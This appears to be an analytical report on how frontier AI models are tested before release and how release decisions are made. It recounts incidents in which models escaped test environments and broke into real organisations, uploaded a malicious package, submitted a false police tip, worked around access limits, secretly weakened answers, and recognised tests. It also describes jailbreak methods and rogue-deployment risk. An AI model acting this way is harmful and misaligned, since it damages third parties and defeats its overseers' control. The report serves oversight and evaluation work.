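In the fifth kind of test, testers try to get past safeguards such as refusals and filters by rewording requests, disguising them or fine-tuning the model. The Code requires more thorough testing of a safeguard the more the case for release depends on it.

A full programme combines several kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, covers tests of safeguards, autonomous work and cyber skills, and stress tests in unusual and extreme situations. Testers can also check the tests by training a model to have a known fault and seeing whether the tests find it. Such a model is called a model organism.

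Under the Code, all this work should produce results that are accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. Ordinary mistakes can make results inaccurate. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic corrected the figures for one coding test in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May. Rerunning tests, reading samples of the transcripts and hiding from graders which version they are marking help catch such errors early.

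### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability through better prompts, more computing time, tools or further training. Samwald and colleagues set two minimum standards. Testers must match the skill and resources of the attackers in their scenarios, and they must give the model the same kind of tools and software it will have in use. Under the Code, the testing team should also have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testers can otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability.

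The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its test score. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows five independent attempts will see at least one success about 67% of the time. Real attackers can usually try again, so a score from single attempts understates what they could achieve. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records some good practice, including flexible computing limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in weapons-related tests.

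Transcripts show signs of weak elicitation when the model refuses instead of trying, a tool crashes, or a run reaches its time limit. A sharp rise in the score after a small change to the prompt is another warning, because a further change might raise it again. The Code tells developers to budget for engineers who can find and fix such problems. Readers should be suspicious of an assessment that reports a low score but not how many runs failed because of refusals, crashes or time limits.

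Tests should also give a model the same tools its customers will use, as two Anthropic models show. In February 2026 the company reported on new tests in which models operated ordinary software through a graphical interface. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were both more susceptible to misuse in some of these settings and knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that some of this behaviour was "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Opus 4.5 was already on the market, and customers were using it to control computers as well as to chat, so even accurate chat tests would not have covered all its uses.

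The Code describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This includes time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The figure is a guideline, so a developer can justify less time for a familiar automated test and should allow more for a new one. Several tests can run in the same four weeks if there are enough people and chips. A developer that allows only five days for a new kind of biological test ought to explain how it completed the work in that time.

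### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team sends 3,000 harmful requests to a finished product, and the product refuses every one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember.

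At one million similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. The team would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 requests are really 30 requests with 100 rewordings each, and the product treats all rewordings of a request alike, there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. An assessment that reports thousands of prompts should also give the number of different situations they cover.

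Attackers increase the risk because they keep trying until something works. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and a skilled attacker will learn from each refusal. A limit of 0.1% may be good enough for a mild harm, such as a rude answer, but it is far from enough for help with a weapon, where the developer also needs evidence about the model's underlying ability and its other safeguards.

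### From test scores to an estimate of harm

A test score describes the model, and the developer still has to connect it to people being hurt. Risk modelling traces the steps in between. Take an invented example in which 200 criminals a year attempt a certain attack on hospitals, and 1% succeed without AI, which makes two attacks a year. Half of them try the new model, 20% of those get round its safeguards, and for that group the success rate rises from 1% to 6%. The number of extra attacks per year is then:

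200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1

The model raises the expected number of attacks from two a year to three. If each attack causes €20 million in damage, the expected damage rises by €20 million a year.

Only two of these numbers come mainly from testing: how often attackers get past the safeguards and how much the model then helps them. The others come from crime records, experts and guesswork. If twice as many attackers get past the safeguards, the extra harm doubles, so a sensible team reports a range and says which assumptions matter most. The calculation is worth doing even if nobody trusts the final figure, because it shows where better evidence would change the answer.

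The Code allows risk estimates in numbers or in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely, with high impact". Words are often the more honest choice for loss of control, because there are no past cases to count. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued in prose that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play the central role, so its conclusion does not cover weapons or cybercrime. Readers can challenge each step of a written argument like this, but they cannot tell from it how small a risk "not significant" means.

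### The shortcut for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A developer that releases a slightly changed model does not always have to repeat every step of the risk assessment. Under the Code, it may classify the model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a particular risk. It can then skip the independent external testing otherwise required for that risk and does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer also need not publish summaries for a model that meets the criteria. It still has to send the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons.

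The earlier model, called the safe reference model, has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report.
- The developer knows enough about how it works. A rival's closed model would normally fail this condition.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

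The new model must then present no materially different risk scenario. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's, except by a negligible margin of error or by small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Nothing else known about the model, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, may materially increase the risk. If the reference model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

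The shortcut makes sense for a cheaper, smaller version of a tested model, because four weeks of bioweapon testing on the weaker model would take experts away from models that need them more. But it also gives developers an incentive to find no difference between the two models. A developer could do this without cheating outright, for example by choosing benchmarks on which both models already score close to 100%, or by putting less effort into drawing out the new model's capabilities than the old one's.

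The point of comparison could also move in small steps. If each model scores two points higher than the last and the developer dismisses every gain as minor, the fifth new model is ten points above the original. The Code partly guards against this by requiring any reference model released since July 2025 to have completed the full process, but it is not clear on whether a model that used the shortcut meets that requirement. The safest practice is to compare every new model with the last one that was fully tested. Anyone checking a claim of similar safety should ask for both models' scores, the settings for each test and the date of the last full assessment.

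### What changes for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so testing only the released version is not enough. The most detailed guidance is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It recommends testing how harmful a well-resourced person could make the model. To simulate this, testers fine-tune the model for harm, edit its weights or alter its internal activity, then measure what it can do. Ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour.

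The framework distinguishes four groups who might misuse a model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model developer. Frontier models are so large that retraining them takes considerable skill and computing power, which mainly the last two groups have. But once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the modified model, ordinary users can download it. Tests should therefore be based on what the most skilled group can do, even when the scenario concerns an amateur.

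Safeguards also provide less protection, because training on a few harmful examples can undo safety training, and an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, a user can supply the missing information in a document. A good test of a filtered model should therefore include runs where the tester supplies such documents.

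Under the framework, developers should also measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get from other models and tools. This is reasonable for a model that offers nothing new. But if every developer compares its model with the latest open release, the baseline rises each time, as it can under the EU shortcut. Because small increases can add up, the framework recommends a periodic review of the overall trend. It also calls for retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

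The results place a model in one of three zones. Green allows full release, yellow allows restricted or staged release, and red means suspension. The limits should be stricter for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave access first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and published the weights only after the safety tests were complete.

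The framework leaves out loss of control because its writers found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. That may be right as a comparison with closed models, but a signatory to the Code still has to assess loss of control for an open-weight model. One of the writers sells the kind of model the framework covers, which is a reason to want outside checks on how the zones are applied.

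### When tests give the wrong answer

The model that people receive sometimes differs from the one that was tested. The developer may train it further after the tests, change its hidden instructions or add a filter. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests related to AI research and development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outsider who tested only the public version on such requests could easily conclude that the underlying model was less capable than it was.

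The team should test at least two versions of the model. Testing the one with the fewest safeguards measures what the model can do, and testing the exact version that will be released shows whether the safeguards work. The team should record the version identifier, system prompt and settings with each result. If these do not match the released product, it should rerun at least the most important tests.

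A model's ability to recognise tests can also spoil the results. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had tested the model on many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, including opportunities to attempt a murder and to frame someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model's written reasoning showed many clear signs that it had recognised the test. Anthropic decided that the results did not represent real behaviour, and it did not report them in full. It also noted that because the variants were so similar, the suite had far fewer independent trials than its size suggested.

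Withholding the full results was defensible, but it left a gap in the evidence. Testers can search the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. More varied and realistic test settings also help, as does comparing behaviour in tests with samples of real use, if privacy rules allow it.

A test becomes saturated when models get nearly everything right, which happens quickly at the current pace of progress. The usual sign is a cluster of recent models scoring close to the maximum. A model that solves all 40 challenges in a set gets the same score whether its ability slightly or vastly exceeds what they require, so a dangerous jump in ability can look like no change. The team then needs harder tasks. Until it has them, it should treat the result as failing to rule out the capability, not as evidence that the model is no more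 dangerous than the last one.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

Cyber testers ask a model to break into a computer system, often with the model's usual safeguards switched off. In 2026 several of these tests reached real organisations. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Willison (2026), the models broke in to get the solutions to the test.

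Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three more organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner gave them access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal prototype model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

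The Haiku tests went wrong because the model recognised that it was being tested, whereas here the models mistook real systems for part of a test. At one point Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. This mistaken belief only partly excuses its actions, because the model still took offensive actions in a follow-up experiment where Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

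Only six of the 141,006 runs led to these break-ins, about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who read 3,000 runs chosen at random would have had an 88% chance of finding none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that even the full review missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

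The rate can be far higher when a model has open internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed such access when it tested Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

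The problem is not confined to hacking exercises. On 9 October Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action on real websites and systems in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee;
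- used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It found a police form about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but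 had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip, dated 18 July, went to spam, and no detective followed it up. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's description of the impact seems fair for this case, but the outcome owed more to luck than to the company's controls. The same form with a more plausible message could have wasted investigators' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. The delay is also a problem for the assessment, because a developer that learns in September what its model did in July may already have made release decisions without that evidence.

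Several precautions follow from these cases. Before a test starts, someone should try every route to the internet rather than rely on a partner's assurance that the routes are closed. The instructions should list the systems the model may touch and the actions it may take, because a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. Someone also needs to watch the runs live and be able to stop them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

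After the October findings, Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Both decisions make testing safer but less realistic. A developer whose product browses the web will need to test it on a convincing copy of the web, or run a small, closely supervised trial on sites whose owners have agreed.

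## Letting outsiders test before release

A developer that tests its own model is judging its own work, usually with a launch date in mind. External evaluators, who may be private or governmental, try things the in-house team did not think of. They also give regulators and customers evidence beyond the developer's own claims. How much they can find depends on the terms they work under, which the developer can set in most places.

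### Setting the terms

The developer first has to decide which outsiders to admit. A government institute can draw on classified knowledge of real attackers, but its leaders and priorities can change with the administration. A specialist non-profit may understand one risk better than anyone but have too few people to test every model. A large consulting firm has enough people but often does other business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its criteria. It takes independence to mean that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

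The developer then chooses which version of the model to give the testers. Testing an early version leaves time to fix what they find, but the results may not apply to the released model. Results from the final version do apply, but there may be little time to act on them. A sensible plan is to let testers start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

With shallow access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer could. This is enough to find a way around a filter, and it exposes few trade secrets. But it is a poor way to study whether a model deceives its testers, who would also want to read its written reasoning. With deep access, evaluators read internal documents and question staff, so they can check how the developer reached its conclusions. This takes up staff time and makes leaks more likely. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers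 had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models is an obvious target.

Evaluators also need enough time to run their tests and follow up odd results. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which is about 15 business days, while the EU Code describes 20 as appropriate for most tests. More time need not delay a launch if the outsiders start during internal use, but it will if they start when the developer considers the model finished.

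It is harder to settle who should pay the evaluator. Evaluators need money to do much testing, but taking it from the developer gives them a reason to please it. METR relies on other funders and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it hired in September 2026. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so a harsh report could damage two business relationships. A fixed fee, owed whatever the findings, removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but the hope of another contract is still an incentive.

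Finally, the developer and the evaluator must agree on who may publish the findings. Developers have good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but they also have commercial reasons to withhold much more. If a developer can veto the whole report, the public will mostly see favorable results. One compromise lets the developer delete confidential passages but allows the evaluator to publish its conclusions and disclose that passages were removed.

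### The EU rule and the industry's objection

Signatories of the EU Code have less freedom over these terms. For each systemic risk, they must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions:

- The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for that risk.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

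The second exception is reasonable for a new risk that few people know how to test, but a developer could also fail to find anyone because it offered poor terms. The Code does not set the size of the allowance for uncertainty, so a developer that finds no evaluator can still go ahead on its own judgement. Anyone checking such a case should ask to see the public call, the terms offered and the reasons candidates gave for declining.

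To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. The Code suggests judging expertise by a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used test, or three years of work in the field.

The developer has to give outside evaluators the same kind of resources as its own testing team. Depending on the test, these can include the model's written reasoning, its raw outputs and internal activity, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators may also need the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, along with enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, it could train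 the model to do well on their questions.

During the drafting, an unsigned industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected that these terms "go far beyond the still-evolving norms". It said that companies gave selected assessors access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. It objected in particular to the draft's call for "non-restrictive" access, and asked the drafters to recognise assessments done after release instead, including outside research and bug bounties.

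The objection has some merit on security, since anyone who can use a model without safeguards could misuse it or lose control of their login. Under the final text, developers should provide "adequate" access, consider the security risk and protect against it. The proposed alternative, a bug bounty that opens after launch, is much weaker because it cannot inform the decision to launch. Company practice has also moved towards the Code since then. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before.

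### Government testers

The main American tester is CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Three newer agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from 5 May 2026. These voluntary agreements are separate from the review window in Executive Order 14409.

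The agreements let CAISI test models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. A private evaluator would struggle to match the classified work, because the best evidence about what a hostile state wants from a model is often secret.

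By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. If it did them all after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. If CAISI spent all of that on evaluations, it could do about 23 a year at roughly $650,000 each, including salaries and computing. Third Way considers that budget too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

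CAISI also lacks stability. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points out that the centre has no permanent legal standing. One director, Collin Burns, lasted four days before the White House forced him out over his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a government that rules out everyone with that background will have few experts to hire.

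The public learns little about the results. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but omits the models' names, the findings and how often a developer changed something as a result. "Tested by CAISI" therefore doesn't mean that a model passed. CAISI does not license releases, and a developer can launch a model after a worrying result.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and also depends on developers for access. It has had much more money, putting its funding at £66 million a year in 2025, and it publishes more of its findings under its own name. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Their public report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model, so early customers could not consult it when deciding whether to use the model. The British institute's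 test of Mythos 5 affected real organisations, which suggests that a bigger budget does not by itself make testing safe.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has recently given private evaluators much closer access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged them permanent access on 12 September, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic named Accenture as a partner six days later and announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. By 30 November all three had evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

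In METR's case, six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators, unlike visiting testers, can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which no test of the finished model would show. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

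Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or about 13 times CAISI's budget. If the plan holds, a firm paid by Anthropic will have far more resources to examine Anthropic's models than the US government has to examine the models of all developers together.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable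 ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

Social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and METR at least discloses them. The point about authority is more serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. METR's main protection is publicity, because Anthropic would have to explain why it had ended the arrangement. That may be enough while the company wants to be seen as careful, but much less so in a dispute over a valuable launch.

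### What outsiders have found

In CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic, outside testers found two weaknesses that the company had missed. According to SecureWorld, testers could get past the company's safety mechanisms by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched both weaknesses. Neither method needed rare equipment or secret knowledge, so a determined attacker could well have found them too.

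In its pilot with the four companies, METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that to change substantially within months. A test of the public product would have missed this risk.

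The most thorough published case is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for release because a company whose models improve faster has less time to prepare safeguards for the next one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

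In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a marked speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, but that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

METR's own estimate, for progress on well-specified tasks, was about two, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Growth in benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Nobody could tell with confidence from these numbers whether the true figure was above or below two, so Anthropic's public wording was too definite. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's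 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

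Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on private judgements of this sort. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop some. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions also concerns safety, since a faster race would leave everyone less time to prepare. Letting a second, unconnected evaluator examine the redacted material would address part of Cotra's concern without revealing the material to competitors.

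Outside reviewers can also get a developer to correct its account. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

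All of these arrangements can miss problems. In June 2026, after Claude Fable 5 had been released, another company found a way around its safeguards and told government officials, who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Third Way traces the export restrictions on the model to what the company told those officials.

### Signs of a weak review

The words "tested by an outside organisation" can describe very different things, and a reader who sees only the tester's name in a launch document cannot tell which is meant. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against treating METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR did that work under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings with outsiders. Nobody formally expected the findings to influence the decision to deploy, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

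The signs below are worth looking for in any assessment that relies on outside testers.

| Sign | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A few days' access | A low score may mean that the testers ran out of time | Start and end dates, number of staff and number of failed runs |
| An early version | Later training or new tools can change the result | The version tested, and any repeat tests on the released one |
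| No right to publish | The developer can bury a bad result | The agreement on publication and a list of redactions |
| Payment tied to a good result | The evaluator loses money by finding a fault | The fee terms and any other business between the two |
| Findings after the release decision | The developer can no longer act on them before launch | The date of the findings beside the date of the decision |

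Some of these matter less for a narrow job. Two days may be plenty to check whether a patch has closed a known gap, and an early version is fine for finding faults that the developer still has time to fix. Late findings can still help with the next model. METR's review of the July models came out just over 16 weeks after the date it concerned, which was too late for any decision made that summer but in time for decisions about the models' successors. Payment that depends on a good result is a serious problem for any job, and a favourable report produced on those terms deserves almost no weight.

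## Deciding whether to release, restrict or hold back

After testing, the developer has scores, red-team notes and perhaps an outside report. A named person or body then compares this evidence with the acceptance criteria and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

### From a test result to a decision

Acceptance criteria often pair a limit on capability, such as a score on a test of cyberattack skills, with a target that the safeguards must meet once the model reaches that limit. The developer can usually still release a model that reaches the limit, but only if its safeguards are strong enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) gives an example of a measurable target, which is that attempts to get round the safeguards should succeed less than 1% of the time. Both the limit and the target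 should be based on a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk the company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Without one, outsiders cannot tell why the limit is a score of 50% rather than 70%.

Suppose a developer sets its limit at a score of 50% on a cyberattack test, and its new model scores 42%. Better elicitation has added 10 points to the scores of the company's earlier models, and attackers could make the same improvements after release. Adding a safety margin of 10 points brings the new model's score to 52%, so the developer should count the limit as reached and meet the safeguard target before releasing the model.

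The result depends on how the developer chooses the margin. Suppose elicitation added 4, 6 and 10 points to three earlier models. Using the average gain, just under 7 points, would put the new model at about 49% and let it pass. For irreversible harm, the largest past gain is the safer choice. A developer that has already put unusual effort into elicitation can argue for a smaller margin, but it should do so before it sees the score.

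Test scores also vary by chance. If the test has 100 independent tasks, a score of 42% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 52%, so the true rate could be above the limit even without better elicitation. With 400 tasks, the interval narrows to about 37% to 47%. A developer that uses a small test therefore needs a larger margin.

Once the limit counts as reached, the next step is to estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. In the earlier invented example of criminals attacking hospitals, 20% of those who tried the model got past its safeguards, resulting in one extra attack a year. A filter that let only 5% through would cut this to one extra attack every four years. The company should use its risk tolerance to decide whether that is low enough. The filter needs its own safety margin because attackers will keep looking for ways around it, and it offers no protection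 against someone who steals the model's weights.

The person who decides whether to release should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date. Banks and nuclear operators separate the people who assess risks from those who run the business, so that commercial pressure is less likely to override a warning. A company of ten people can do a simple version of this, in which the founder decides, a colleague with no stake in the launch can object in writing, and the company keeps a dated record of the evidence, the decision and any objection.

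### The criteria at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table compares the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | "High" and "Critical" levels | Thresholds that trigger stricter safety levels | "Critical Capability Levels", mostly one per risk |
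| Target for safeguards against misuse | Resist attempts to get round them, monitor use, limit access to trusted users | Make it highly unlikely that realistic attackers can consistently get dangerous help | A reasoned case that the safeguards are adequate |
| If safeguards fall short | Halt further development at the Critical level | Pause training of more capable models; version 3 dropped the unilateral pledge | No clear, binding commitment to stop |
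| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by a safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Overall grade | 33% | 34% | 20% |

OpenAI comes closest to setting numerical limits. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its limit for AI that improves itself is reached when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. But OpenAI does not state what probability of severe harm it would accept, so two careful readers could apply the same definition and disagree about a release.

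Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term. It also sets no acceptance criteria for its levels of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because it considers those levels exploratory. This is candid about the state of the science, but it lets the company decide case by case on one of the four risks that the EU Code requires it to assess. All three companies also allow themselves to consider rivals' conduct when judging what is acceptable.

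Anthropic replaced its graded version in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause, and that Anthropic explained the change at length. In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic assesses catastrophic risk using both its models' capabilities and its safeguards. An overall judgement like this can include evidence that a single threshold would leave out, but outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has broken its own rule. Later in 2026, Anthropic was on version 3.3 and Google DeepMind on version 3.1, so anyone checking a decision needs the version that was in force when the company made it.

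### How the study graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. Companies received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises earning more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher assessed the first three areas and another assessed governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

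The overall grades ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with a company that copied the best provision any AI company already has on each criterion. It would have scored 54%, three times the median.

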